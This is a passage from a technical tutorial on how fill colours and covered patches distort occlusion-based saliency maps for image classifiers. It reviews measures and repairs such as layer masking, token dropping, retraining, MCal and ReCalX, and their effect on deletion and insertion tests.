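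A pile-up of predictions can also occur without a fill artefact. A network with less evidence may default to a class that was common in its training data, and covering every dog in a set of park photographs may well produce many predictions of "park bench". Checking which classes gain helps distinguish the two causes. If black squares are causing an artefact, the gains are more likely to go to classes that resemble them, such as mazes and crosswords, than to benches.

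### Put a number on the shift

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* measures the pile-up with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two sets of proportions. Let *p* be the share of uncovered images that the network assigns to a class, and *q* the share of covered images that it assigns to the same class:

missingness bias = sum over all classes of *q* × ln(*q*/*p*)

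Suppose a network labels half of a set of brain scans "healthy" and half "tumour", but labels 80% "healthy" after someone covers irrelevant regions. The measure is then 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.19. It would be zero if the shares had not changed, and 0.69 if the network labelled every covered scan "healthy".

The measure needs no labels from doctors, because it uses only the network's own predictions. But it compares only the totals, so changes in opposite directions cancel. If 20 of 100 scans change from "tumour" to "healthy" and another 20 change the other way, the measure is zero although 40% of the predictions have changed. The share of changed predictions is therefore worth reporting as well. A high value doesn't always indicate a fault, because a shift towards "healthy" would be correct if the patches hid the tumours.

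With many classes and few images, some classes may never appear among the uncovered predictions. Then *p* is zero for those classes, and the measure becomes infinite if even one covered image is assigned to any of them. Adding one to every count before computing the shares avoids this. With small samples, the measure can also be above zero by chance. Comparing two random halves of the uncovered images gives a rough estimate of this chance value.

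Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) suggest an even quicker test in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, although they present it as a term in a theorem. The test is to run the network on an image that consists entirely of fill. If the fill is uninformative, the network should assign each class a probability equal to its frequency, which is 0.1% each for 1,000 equally common classes. They call the gap between these probabilities and the network's actual output the "perturbation baseline bias". Measuring it for a flat colour takes one run of the model. If the network classifies a plain grey image as "fog" with 60% probability, grey is a poor fill for studying fog. A fill that passes this test can still cause artefacts at patch edges, because an image that is all fill has no such edges.

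Their experiments concern calibration, meaning whether a network's confidence matches its accuracy. Among predictions made with 80% confidence, a well calibrated network is right 80% of the time. If covering part of an image breaks this match, a map made from probabilities will contain changes that don't reflect how much evidence the patch removed. Decker and colleagues measured the calibration error on at least 5,000 ImageNet images with different shares covered. These are the averages, where zero would be perfect:

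| Network | Zero fill | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.224 | 0.247 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.163 | 0.035 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 0.094 | 0.014 |
| SigLIP (image and text model) | 0.072 | 0.026 |

Covering may not be the main reason ResNet-50 looks worst. When Decker and colleagues rescaled its logits with a single number fitted on uncovered photographs, its average error under the zero fill fell from 0.224 to 0.060, so most of the error was probably a general problem with this network's confidence. The same correction left DenseNet121 with an error of 0.097 and raised the vision transformer's to 0.117, so covering seems to cause more of the error in those two.

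For most of the image models, the error grew as more of the image was covered, but ResNet-50's error was largest when little was covered. A small patch therefore doesn't guarantee trustworthy probabilities. Both convolutional networks in the table are designs from the 2010s, and the 2026 brain-scan work used a vision transformer, so these measurements don't show how newer convolutional networks respond to a patch. Anyone using a newer one should run the class count on it rather than assume it behaves like ResNet-50.

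### Use an out-of-distribution detector

An out-of-distribution detector scores how much each image differs from the training data. It seems an obvious way to check covered images, since it could flag every patch position that makes the image too strange to trust.

Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, built such a score into the map itself. Their detector compares an image's internal features with a stored direction for each class and keeps the highest similarity, *h*. They turn this into an inlier score between 0 and 1:

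inlier score = (*h* of covered image − *h* of all-grey image) / (*h* of original image − *h* of all-grey image)

Values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1. If the original has a similarity of 0.8, the all-grey image 0.2 and the covered image 0.5, the inlier score is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

They then multiply each covered image's probability by its inlier score. In RISE this works as intended, because the map is an average of those probabilities and a strange image adds less to it. An occlusion map subtracts the covered image's score, however, and the same multiplication then has the opposite effect. The formula for occlusion, as printed, amounts to:

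importance = *f*(*x*) − inlier score × *f*(*x* with patch)

Suppose the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.8 when a patch with an inlier score of 0.5 covers the wall. Ordinary occlusion gives the wall an importance of 0.1, but the printed formula gives 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. The formula makes the wall appear more important when the covered image is stranger, and a correction for strangeness should do the reverse. Even if the patch left the probability at 0.9, the formula would give the wall an importance of 0.45.

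The printed formula is also missing a closing bracket, so Qiu and colleagues may have meant to multiply the whole difference by the inlier score. That would give 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a sensible reduction. But they describe the method as adjusting the covered image's probability, which fits the formula as printed. It is worth checking the code before using the method.

Multiplying the whole difference by the inlier score would leave another problem. The detector measures how strongly an image resembles its best-matching class, and hiding a dog's face lowers that resemblance even if the fill is perfect. A photograph of an empty lawn might also score low, although nothing in it is artificial. The inlier score therefore drops both when the patch looks strange and when the object is hidden, so scaling by it would shrink the importance of the regions that matter most.

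The results for occlusion maps were mixed. Qiu and colleagues tested two networks on two datasets with a 50-pixel patch. In a deletion test, which covers regions from most to least important, the weighted maps did better than ordinary ones for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and worse in the other three combinations of network and dataset. The 39 people in their user study clearly preferred the weighted maps, but they saw only ten pairs of occlusion maps, drawn from images where the two versions visibly differed. People may also prefer a map because it outlines the object neatly, whether or not it describes the network more accurately.

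The inlier score is more useful as a separate picture next to the occlusion map. If a background area has high importance and a low inlier score, the patch is a likely cause of the high importance, since there was no object there to hide. But training the detector for ImageNet took Qiu and colleagues 144 hours on four graphics processors, although scoring each covered image was quick after that.

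### Detectors and colour

An out-of-distribution detector can compare fills fairly only if it detects artefacts of all colours equally well. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that most of the 40 detectors they tested don't. Their test images contained small foreign objects, such as ink marks on photographs of skin. Detection was usually better when the object's colour resembled the part of the image that the classifier had learned to use. For a classifier of reddish skin lesions, one common detector scored 31.5% higher on red ink than on black ink.

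Their chest X-ray experiment comes closest to occluding an image with a patch. They trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts, which look bright in X-rays, and then placed a square at a random position in each test image. The square covered 1% of the image, or about 22 by 22 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. Detection was about 6% worse for very dark squares than for very bright ones. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, the dark squares became easier to detect, by about 4%. The squares were the same in both cases, so the change must come from what the networks had learned.

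A detector could therefore flag a white fill but miss a black one simply because the relevant organ is bright. A patch that a detector misses can still harm the classifier's performance. Purple ink, which the detectors often missed, lowered the skin classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points, compared with 9 for black ink.

The headline figure makes the evidence on ink look stronger than it is. The supplement to *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* lists only 22 images with red ink alone, against 839 with black. The significance test compared red ink with green, which also had only 22 images, across 25 trained networks. It shows that the result was consistent across networks for those few photographs, but other photographs might give a different result. The recoloured images are better evidence. Anthony and colleagues edited photographs that had a colour chart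 at the edge, turning red, orange and yellow charts black and giving charts of other colours the average colour of a lesion. Nearly all the detectors still did better on the lesion-like colours.

The size of the effect depends on the detector. Those that use features from a network's hidden layers lost 7.1 percentage points on average when the colour was unlike the lesion, and those that use its output or last features lost 1.5. The inlier score of Qiu and colleagues relies on the last features, so its colour bias may be small, but it wasn't among the 40 detectors tested. The choice of layer also matters. In the supplement, red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black with some layers of the same network. One detector rebuilds each image with a diffusion model and measures how much the copy differs from the original. It did no worse with unlike colours in any of the three tests on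 skin images.

The effect of fill colour also depends on the size of the filled area. Anthony and colleagues left out colour charts that covered more than 10% of the image, because those were easy to detect whatever their colour. A typical sliding patch covers about 4% of the image, which is within the range where colour makes a difference, but LIME's images have half their area replaced and fall outside it.

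The choice between black and magenta should therefore not be based on which gets the higher inlier score. It is safer to compare scores between positions covered with the same colour. Before doing so, one can test the detector by pasting squares of the intended fill onto a few hundred ordinary images and counting how many it flags. If it misses most of them, a clean result on the map is only weak evidence that the map is free of fill artefacts.

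## Removing the artefact by changing the model or its output

Besides choosing a better fill, one can deal with an artefact by keeping the covered pixels out of the network's calculations, training the network to cope with them, or correcting its scores afterwards. Each of these methods alters the network to some degree, so the new map may no longer describe the original network.

### Layer masking in convolutional networks

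Balasubramanian and Feizi designed layer masking to run a convolutional network on an image with a hole in it. The program keeps a mask alongside the image, with a 1 for each visible cell and a 0 for each covered one. At each layer, it empties the covered cells, pads the inside edge of the hole with averages of the neighbouring cells, runs the layer, and works out which output cells count as visible.

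The padding step is called neighbour padding. Suppose the two left columns of a small feature map are visible and the rest are covered.

| Visible | Visible | Covered, filled in pass 1 | Covered, filled in pass 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 10 | 7 | 6.5 |

In the first pass, each covered cell that touches a visible one, directly or diagonally, takes the average of the visible cells it touches. The middle cell of the third column touches 4, 4 and 10, so it becomes 6. The second pass treats these new values as known and fills the next column from them. The top cell there becomes (4 + 6)/2 = 5. The program makes as many passes as the filter is wide, so a filter that touches any visible cell never reaches past the padding.

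An edge filter that subtracts each cell from the one to its right gives −4, −4 and −10 at the border if the covered cells hold zeros, and 0, 2 and −3 after neighbour padding. The padding is in effect a local-average fill, except that the program discards it after each layer and computes a new one from the next layer's values.

Max pooling then carries the mask forward by taking the largest mask value under each position of the layer's filter. An output cell counts as visible if the filter touched at least one visible cell, so the hole shrinks. For example, a 3 by 3 filter moving one cell at a time turns a hole 20 cells wide into one 18 cells wide. If the program instead discarded every output that touched the hole, the visible part would shrink at each layer and could soon vanish.

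ResNet-50 adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output. A cell in the sum counts as visible only if it is visible in both the input and the output. The input has the larger hole, so this addition stops the hole from closing inside a block.

The last step corrects the average at the end of the network. Suppose a channel has the value 2 in 45 visible cells of the final 7 by 7 map, and the other four cells are covered and count as zero. The plain average is 90/49 = 1.84. Layer masking divides this by the share of visible cells, 45/49, which restores the value to 2. Without this correction, any hole would lower the channel's average even if the values in the visible cells stayed the same.

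With random 16-pixel squares covered, layer masking more than doubled the area under ResNet-50's accuracy curve, from 0.240 with grey paint to 0.577, and accuracy stayed above 70% even with half of the image removed. Much of the benefit comes from the early layers. Averaged over several ways of choosing what to cover, masking only the first two residual blocks scored 0.510, compared with 0.440 for grey paint and 0.560 for masking every layer. Balasubramanian and Feizi also describe masking only the first convolution, which would be the closest to an ordinary local-average fill, but their table has no score for it, so it isn't clear how much of the gain a good fill could achieve alone.

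LIME's maps improved too. Their match with the object's position was 0.020 with black squares, 0.078 with grey squares and 0.250 with layer masking. Balasubramanian and Feizi also ran a test that doesn't assume the network relies on the object. They took the 20 squares that LIME ranked highest, painted them grey and measured how often the network was still right. Accuracy was 70.1% when LIME had used black paint, 60.9% when it had used grey and 33.4% when it had used layer masking. Because the test paints squares grey, one would expect it to favour the LIME maps made with grey, which makes layer masking's lead more convincing.

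Layer masking isn't the best choice for every network. With the same random squares, the ResNet-50 whose training had included greyed-out regions scored 0.723 with grey paint and 0.605 with layer masking, and EfficientNet scored 0.661 and 0.561. These networks learned to ignore grey in training, but their training images had no holes like those layer masking creates. Grey paint can still reveal the object's outline, though, and layer masking remained useful in EfficientNet and MobileNet for objects with distinctive shapes, such as megaliths and hammerhead sharks.

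The hole may also leave a trace, because neighbour padding repeats the values around it, which gives those values extra influence on the next layer.

### Token dropping in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each square into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the square's content and position. In each of the following layers, an operation called self-attention gives every token a weighted average of information from all the tokens. Self-attention works with any number of tokens, so the program can delete a token after adding the position information and before the first of these layers.

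Suppose one token draws on four others with weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If the program deletes the token with 40%, softmax spreads the weight over the remaining three in the same proportions, as 50%, 33% and 17%. If the program instead painted that token's square of the image black, the token would stay in the list and information about a black square would enter the average. Token dropping needs no fill colour, so LIME can't give different maps for different fill colours.

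In the tests described earlier, ViT-S with token dropping performed far better than ResNet-50 with black squares. Jain and colleagues kept the comparison fairly even by choosing models of similar size (22 million weights for ViT-S and 26 million for ResNet-50) and training both with random crops and mirror images as the only augmentations, so neither had learned to ignore covered areas.

They also tested whether LIME's maps are specific to the network they explain. For each network, they compared four rankings of the regions: LIME's ranking for that network, for a copy trained from a different random start, and for the other architecture, plus a random ranking. They removed the top-ranked regions and counted how many predictions changed. When they blacked out regions for ResNet-50, all four rankings changed predictions at roughly the same rate, so LIME's map was no better than chance by this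 test. When they dropped tokens from ViT-S, the network's own map changed the most predictions and the copy's came second, while the other two changed few.

A shortened token list could itself be out-of-distribution, because ViT-S always receives all 196 tokens in ordinary training. Jain and colleagues therefore trained another ViT-S with half of the tokens dropped at random, and it behaved much like the original when they removed parts of images. If short lists had disrupted the original model, this training should have made a clear difference.

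Tokens can only be dropped as whole squares, so when a patch covers part of a token, Jain and colleagues drop all of it. A 45-pixel patch touches three or four tokens in each direction, depending on its position, so the region removed is 48 or 64 pixels wide. Moving the patch by 9 pixels can also leave the set of dropped tokens unchanged. A 48-pixel patch with a stride of 16 pixels is simpler and needs 144 runs on a 224-pixel image.

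Token dropping doesn't work for convolutional networks because their filters need a complete grid. A token keeps its position when its neighbours are removed, but a pixel's position is its place in the grid, so deleting a square from the middle would push together pixels that were never neighbours. Layer masking is the nearest equivalent. Switching from a convolutional network to a transformer could give cleaner maps, but they would describe the transformer instead of the original network.

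### Training on covered images

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argue that a fill is uninformative only if the network has learned to treat it as uninformative. They use this idea to evaluate importance methods in a procedure called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR).

ROAR ranks the pixels of every training and test image with the method under test and replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the mean of each channel. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Accuracy should fall further when the method is better at finding useful pixels. Hooker and colleagues trained five ResNet-50 networks on each altered dataset to average out random differences between training runs.

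When 90% of the pixels were replaced at random, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify the image, but the ordinary network could use hardly any of it.

It would be wrong to attribute the whole 63-point gap to fill artefacts, because training may also have taught the new networks to recognise objects from scattered pixels, which the ordinary network had no reason to learn. Scattered single pixels also alter an image much more harshly than one sliding square does.

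Hooker and colleagues showed the need for retraining more clearly on a small artificial dataset with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information. They removed the 12 useless inputs first, which is the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, the model's accuracy still fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless inputs, 75% of the total, were gone. When they applied ROAR to photographs, three common gradient-based importance methods did no better than a random ranking.

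Jain and colleagues reduced the computation needed by training one ResNet-50 with a random half of the 16-pixel squares blacked out and using it for all their tests. Much more of an image could be removed before its predictions changed than with the ordinary ResNet-50. LIME's maps for it could also be distinguished from random ones, and the map made for the network itself did best. Training took around 20 hours on four graphics processors.

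The main objection to retraining is that conclusions about the new network may not hold for the original, whose behaviour needed explaining. Jain and colleagues raise this objection against ROAR. For example, a correct map of the cat-or-dog classifier that relied on a watermark would highlight the watermark in the cat photographs. ROAR would then cover the watermark and train a new network, which could learn to recognise ears and muzzles instead, or learn that a grey corner means "cat". Accuracy would hardly fall, so the correct map would score badly.

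Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained networks differ from the original ones. They argue that if accuracy falls when some pixels are missing, those pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the pixels were useless or others carry the same information. In the second case, accuracy should drop suddenly once enough of the image is covered to remove the last copy.

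This is a reasonable defence of using ROAR to compare methods across a dataset, but it doesn't deal with the watermark. A new network can use ears and muzzles as evidence in place of the watermark, even though the old one ignored them. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly describes ROAR as more an indicator of the dataset's key features than a measure of one model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR scores, so a map's score can partly reflect how blurry it is.

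*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2026), however, still calls the shift in the inputs a major concern for tests that alter images and run the existing model on them without retraining it.

A better answer to the objection is to deploy the retrained network. It is then the network that needs explaining, and covered images are ordinary inputs for it. This suits a team that is still developing its model. The training should include covers like those the map will use, but Balasubramanian and Feizi warn that this may be infeasible if the covers' shapes vary widely. Their broken-mask experiment also showed that such training won't stop the network from recognising an object by the outline of its cover.

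For a network already in use, one can compare maps from the original and retrained versions. If a region is important only in the original's map, the fill may be the cause, or the original may depend on that region in a way that retraining removed. Agreement between the maps is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the two networks work alike.

### MCal: a correction to the logits

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, from March 2026, proposes leaving the network frozen and correcting its output. The method is called MCal. If *z* is the list of logits for a covered image, the corrected list is:

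*z′* = *Wz* + *b*

Here *b* holds one number per class, which raises or lowers that class's logit by the same amount on every image. *W* is a square grid of weights with a row and a column for each class, so it can use one class's logit to adjust another's. Together, *W* and *b* contain 16 + 4 = 20 numbers for a network with four classes, and 1,001,000 for one with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

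Suppose a scan with a visible tumour has logits of 2 for "healthy" and 1 for "tumour" after someone covers an irrelevant region. The probability of a tumour is then 27%. If *b* lowers "healthy" by 1.4, the probability rises to 60% and the prediction changes back to "tumour".

One fits *W* and *b* by running the network on many images with and without covers. The target for each covered image is the network's predicted class for the same image uncovered, so the method needs no human labels. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is −ln of the target's probability under the corrected logits. In the example, the correction lowers the loss from 1.31 to 0.51.

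This loss is convex in *W* and *b*, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. It is convex because the cross-entropy is convex in the corrected logits, and each corrected logit is a weighted sum of the entries of *W* and *b*, with the network's fixed logits as weights. A convex function of weighted sums is also convex in the variables being summed. In the tests of different dataset sizes, each fit finished within five seconds.

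The paper goes slightly too far in adding that the fit always arrives at the same solution. Adding the same amount to every class's logit changes neither the probabilities nor the loss, so many choices of *W* and *b* are equally good. These choices can give different maps if the map shows a single corrected logit. Mapping a probability or the difference between two logits is safer because it avoids this ambiguity.

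Missingness bias varies with the share of the image covered, so MCal works best with a separate calibrator for each share. For images, the researchers fitted one for each multiple of 1/16 from 0 to 15/16 and recommend using the one closest to the share covered. A 45-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image covers 4%, so the calibrator for 1/16 would apply at every position of the patch.

The three image datasets contain brain scans, chest X-rays and microscope pictures of breast tissue. For each one, *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* compares MCal with a mean fill, fine-tuning on covered images, and attention masking, which makes a vision transformer ignore the covered tokens. The table gives the missingness bias on the Kullback-Leibler measure described earlier, where lower is better.

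| Images | No repair (black) | Mean fill | Retraining | Attention masking | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.022 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |

MCal had the lowest bias on two of these datasets and on all five datasets of text or tabular data. On the brain scans, retraining did about eleven times better than MCal. The comparison also favours MCal because it used a different calibrator for each share covered, while the retrained network had to handle them all. According to the paper's appendix, a single calibrator for all shares typically does worse than retraining.

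Attention masking hardly helped, which is surprising given how well token dropping worked for Jain and colleagues. This may be partly because the measure counts a shift towards "healthy" as bias even when the covers hide the tumour, which will often happen with up to 15/16 of a scan covered.

### Is the bias superficial?

The paper concludes from MCal's success that missingness bias is often a "superficial artifact" of the output rather than a deep fault in the network. This conclusion has some support. MCal gives two covered images with identical logits the same corrected logits, so it can only use information that survived in the network's output. The calibrated models were more accurate than the uncorrected ones on covered images, which suggests that useful information survived and the network weighted it badly.

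All three image tests used the same vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The clearest evidence of missingness bias comes from ResNets, and the transformers that Jain and colleagues tested had less of it even with a black fill. A linear correction might not be enough for a ResNet whose logits for a half-covered dog mostly reflect the mask's resemblance to a crossword. The paper acknowledges that the bias may be harder to fix in some types of model.

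Because the measure compares only class totals, a low value also doesn't show that a map assigns importance to the right regions. The paper does test the maps on brain scans. With calibrated models, the regions that LIME and another method, SHAP, ranked highest were better at preserving the prediction on their own. This test is more relevant, but it scores the corrected model's map by running that same model on covered scans, so it can't show whether the map is accurate for the original model.

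In an occlusion map of one logit, *b* alone only shifts every importance value by the same amount, because all positions of a fixed-size patch use the same calibrator. In the earlier example of a dog on a lawn, the black patch gave the muzzle an importance of 4.9 and the lawn 2.6. If *b* adds 2 to the Labrador logit of every covered image, and the uncovered score stays the same, the values become 2.9 and 0.6. The lawn now looks unimportant, as it should, but the order of the patches can't change, so a patch with an unusually large artefact still ranks too high.

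A full *W* can change the order. Suppose the black patch raises the "crossword puzzle" logit by 4 on the lawn but by 1 on the muzzle. If *W* adds half of the crossword logit to the Labrador logit, the lawn's importance falls by 2, to 0.6, and the muzzle's falls by 0.5, to 4.4. This would be a real repair as long as the crossword logit tracks the artefact and not something in the photograph.

With many classes, however, a full *W* has so many weights that it can overfit. The paper suggests keeping only the diagonal weights, so that each class's logit affects only itself. If those weights are positive, the correction again preserves the ranking within a map of a single logit. The comparison includes a calibrator of this form, called Platt calibration, which left the bias at 0.127, 0.202 and 0.166 on the three image datasets, close to the uncorrected values. The researchers may have fitted it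 differently from MCal, but the result gives little reason to expect a diagonal correction to help much on ImageNet.

### Calibrating confidence

Decker and colleagues' method, ReCalX, aims to correct a different fault, the mismatch between a network's confidence and its accuracy on covered images. It divides all the logits by a number *T*, called the temperature, before softmax turns them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 lowers the network's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The division doesn't change the order of the classes within an image, so the network's predictions stay the same.

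Like MCal, ReCalX groups images by how much of them is covered and uses a separate correction for each group. For each group, Decker and colleagues chose *T* using 200 labelled images, each covered in ten ways. With a zero fill, the average calibration error fell from 0.224 to 0.009 for ResNet-50 and from 0.094 to 0.005 for the vision transformer. These errors were far lower than with the single number fitted on uncovered images.

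They explain why this should matter with an equation for how useful a set of visible regions appears to be. Usefulness here means how far the network's average loss falls when those regions are visible, compared with covering the whole image:

apparent usefulness = baseline bias + information − calibration error

The information term measures how much information the network's output contains about the true class, and dividing by *T* doesn't change it. The baseline bias, which can be seen by running the network on an image of pure fill, makes every set of regions look more useful. Calibration error makes them look less useful, by an amount that can differ between sets, so it could put the sets in the wrong order.

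The equation applies to averages over a dataset. For the map of a single image, Decker and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error that poor calibration can cause, but it is too loose to be useful. As printed, the limit on the average squared error at 95% confidence is at least √(8 ln 20) ≈ 4.9, even for a perfectly calibrated network. Importance values that are differences between probabilities lie between −1 and 1, so their squared error cannot exceed 4.

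One method tested in the ReCalX experiments covers a single region at a time, as an occlusion map does. The experiments measured how much this method's maps changed when the image changed very slightly. With a zero fill, ReCalX reduced this measure, averaged over 200 images, from 0.965 to 0.825 for ResNet-50 and from 1.041 to 0.880 for the vision transformer. More stable maps are an improvement, but they may still contain fill artefacts, because these can be stable too.

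Evidence that the maps find the right features comes mainly from tabular data. On an electricity dataset, removing the three highest-ranked features and retraining the model raised the loss by 33% when the ranking was made after calibration, compared with 24% for the original ranking. For photographs, Decker and colleagues show four examples in which the calibrated map focuses more on the object. They picked examples where the two maps differed substantially, so these don't show how often calibration helps.

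Dividing the logits by a temperature can reorder the positions in a sliding-patch map of probabilities, but not in a map of one logit, because every score in that map is divided by the same number. Suppose that with the patch at one position, "Labrador" ties with a single rival and every other class is far behind. Its probability is 50% at any temperature. With the patch at a second position, the Labrador logit is 3 and ten rivals have logits of 0, so its probability is 67% at a temperature of 1 but 31% at a temperature of 2. Raising the temperature therefore makes the second position the more important one. The new probabilities may be more accurate on average, but the network's logits haven't changed, so they still contain any extra evidence for "crossword puzzle" that the patch created.

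### What each repair requires

The choice of repair often depends on how much access one has to the model. Someone who receives only the predicted class name can't use any of these repairs.

| Repair | Suitable models | Access needed | Extra data or computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer masking | Convolutional networks | Weights and the code of each layer | None before making the map |
| Token dropping | Vision transformers | Weights and the code that handles the token list | None before making the map |
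| Training on covered images | Any network | Training code and training data | A full training run or fine-tuning |
| MCal | Any classifier | Logits for all classes | Covered and uncovered versions of many images, without labels |
| ReCalX | Any classifier | Logits for all classes | A few hundred labelled images, covered to different degrees |

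## Using occlusion to score saliency maps

Researchers also use occlusion to test saliency maps, including maps made without it, such as Grad-CAM's. They cover the regions that a map ranks highest, and if the model's output barely changes, the map is probably wrong. But the covered images contain the same fill artefacts as those used to make an occlusion map, so the test score partly measures the model's response to the fill.

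### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two most common tests together with RISE in 2018. The deletion test covers regions from most to least important and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. A good map makes the probability fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the regions in the same order, so a larger area is better.

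The table gives invented deletion curves for a good map and a random order, first with a mild fill and then with a harsh one.

| Share covered | Good map, mild fill | Random order, mild fill | Good map, harsh fill | Random order, harsh fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 75% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
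| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Area | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Each strip's area is the average of its two end values times its width. For example, the first strip of the first curve has an area of (0.90 + 0.30)/2 × 0.25 = 0.15. With the mild fill, the good map beats the random order by 0.30. With the harsh fill, the lead shrinks to 0.01 because covering any part of the image destroys the model's confidence. The good map's score also improves from 0.25 to 0.20 under the harsh fill, so areas measured with different fills are not comparable.

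Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion, because a good classifier can often recognise what is in a small blurred region. For insertion they used a blurred starting image, because pieces of photograph on a blank canvas have sharp edges that can mislead the classifier. Other papers use the same names for different procedures. *FRInGe* (2026) uses a local-average blur for both tests. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, report a "pixel deletion" score that covers the least important pixels first, so a high score is good.

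These choices can change which method ranks first. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 saliency methods, using a ResNet-50 and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the fill. The insertion ranking was steadier, but this is weak evidence that the insertion test is reliable, because about 80% of the insertion score came from images that were far out-of-distribution, judged by their distance from the nearest training image in the network's features. The insertion test starts with an image made entirely of fill, so it rewards the map that gets the network out of that state soonest. Deletion scores came mostly from images closer to ordinary photographs but still depended on the fill, so a low out-of-distribution score doesn't make a test reliable either.

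### The breast MRI study

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, September 2026) shows in a real model how a fill can hide the difference between a useful saliency map and a random one. The study tested maps for a model that sorts breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". The model processes each scan slice by slice with DINOv3, a pretrained vision transformer, and a second transformer combines the slices. The full model classified 57% of the 116 test samples correctly.

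They covered the scans in steps of 5%, in four ways. The scans' intensities had been normalised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. "Black" was −10 and "white" was 10, both outside the range found in the test scans. The third fill was the lowest intensity in each scan. The fourth method, attention masking, paints nothing and instead keeps the transformer from using the covered patches. These are the deletion scores, where lower is better:

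| Covering | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.008 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.077 |
| Lowest intensity in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.153 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.176 |

When attention masking replaces black fill, Grad-CAM's score improves by only 0.011, while the random order's score gets worse by 0.157. The gap therefore grows almost entirely because covering random patches no longer destroys the model's confidence. With attention masking, the model can still use the remaining patches, so its confidence depends on which ones are removed.

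The scores for black patches support this explanation. Suppose black patches made the model output the same three probabilities for every scan. If the test tracks the probability of the class that each scan is grouped under, the average score would then be 1/3, because the study weights the three classes equally and the three probabilities add up to one. With black patches, the random order and all the saliency methods in the comparison scored between 0.346 and 0.358, just above 1/3. The small excess could come from the first few steps, before the black patches determined the output.

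A good ranking can also score about 1/3, as Grad-CAM does with attention masking, because hiding the evidence for a class lowers its probability. A score of 0.336 is therefore hard to interpret without the score of a random order under the same covering.

Poolpol and colleagues attribute the small gap with black fill to strong out-of-distribution artefacts, and the third row of the table suggests that black's extreme value was the main cause. Filling patches with an intensity that occurs in the scan gives a gap of 0.153, a little smaller than the gap with attention masking. But distance from the normal range can't be the whole explanation, because white is as extreme as black and gives a gap almost ten times as large.

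The larger gap may also exaggerate how good Grad-CAM is. Covering patches in random order scatters them, so each covered patch usually has a visible neighbour that may contain similar information. A saliency map tends to cover one compact area. Part of the gap could therefore come from the shape of the covered area rather than its location. A map from another scan would be a stricter control than a random order, because it is equally compact but in the wrong place.

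The study also concludes that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the covering, but the evidence is weak for the two best methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout. Their scores differ by at most 0.010 under any of the four coverings, with overlapping confidence intervals. A third method, GMAR, has an attention-masking score of 0.412 in one table and 0.445 in another, so small differences between scores are not strong evidence.

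Results from one transformer don't establish how large the problem is in convolutional networks. Attention masking isn't available for them, and layer masking, the closest substitute, may give different results. The model's modest accuracy also matters, because confidence that starts low has less room to fall. In any network, though, if every covering brings the probability to the same value, the areas will be nearly equal and the test can't distinguish between maps.

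### Four LIME maps on ResNet-50

Something similar happens in a convolutional network. Jain and colleagues compared LIME maps using a top-k ablation test, which covers only the *k* highest-ranked regions. With black squares, the test could not distinguish ResNet-50's own map from another network's map or a random ranking. They conclude that the bias from the black squares influenced the predictions more than the importance of the regions did.

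However, LIME had also used black squares to make its maps, so the maps themselves may have been poor. Balasubramanian and Feizi's results suggest that this was part of the problem. Painting LIME's top 20 squares grey reduced ResNet-50's performance far more when the maps were made with layer masking than when they were made with black paint. A test with painted squares can therefore distinguish between maps on a ResNet-50, at least when the paint is grey and covers a tenth of the image. If all the maps in a test score alike, the test, the maps or both may be at fault.

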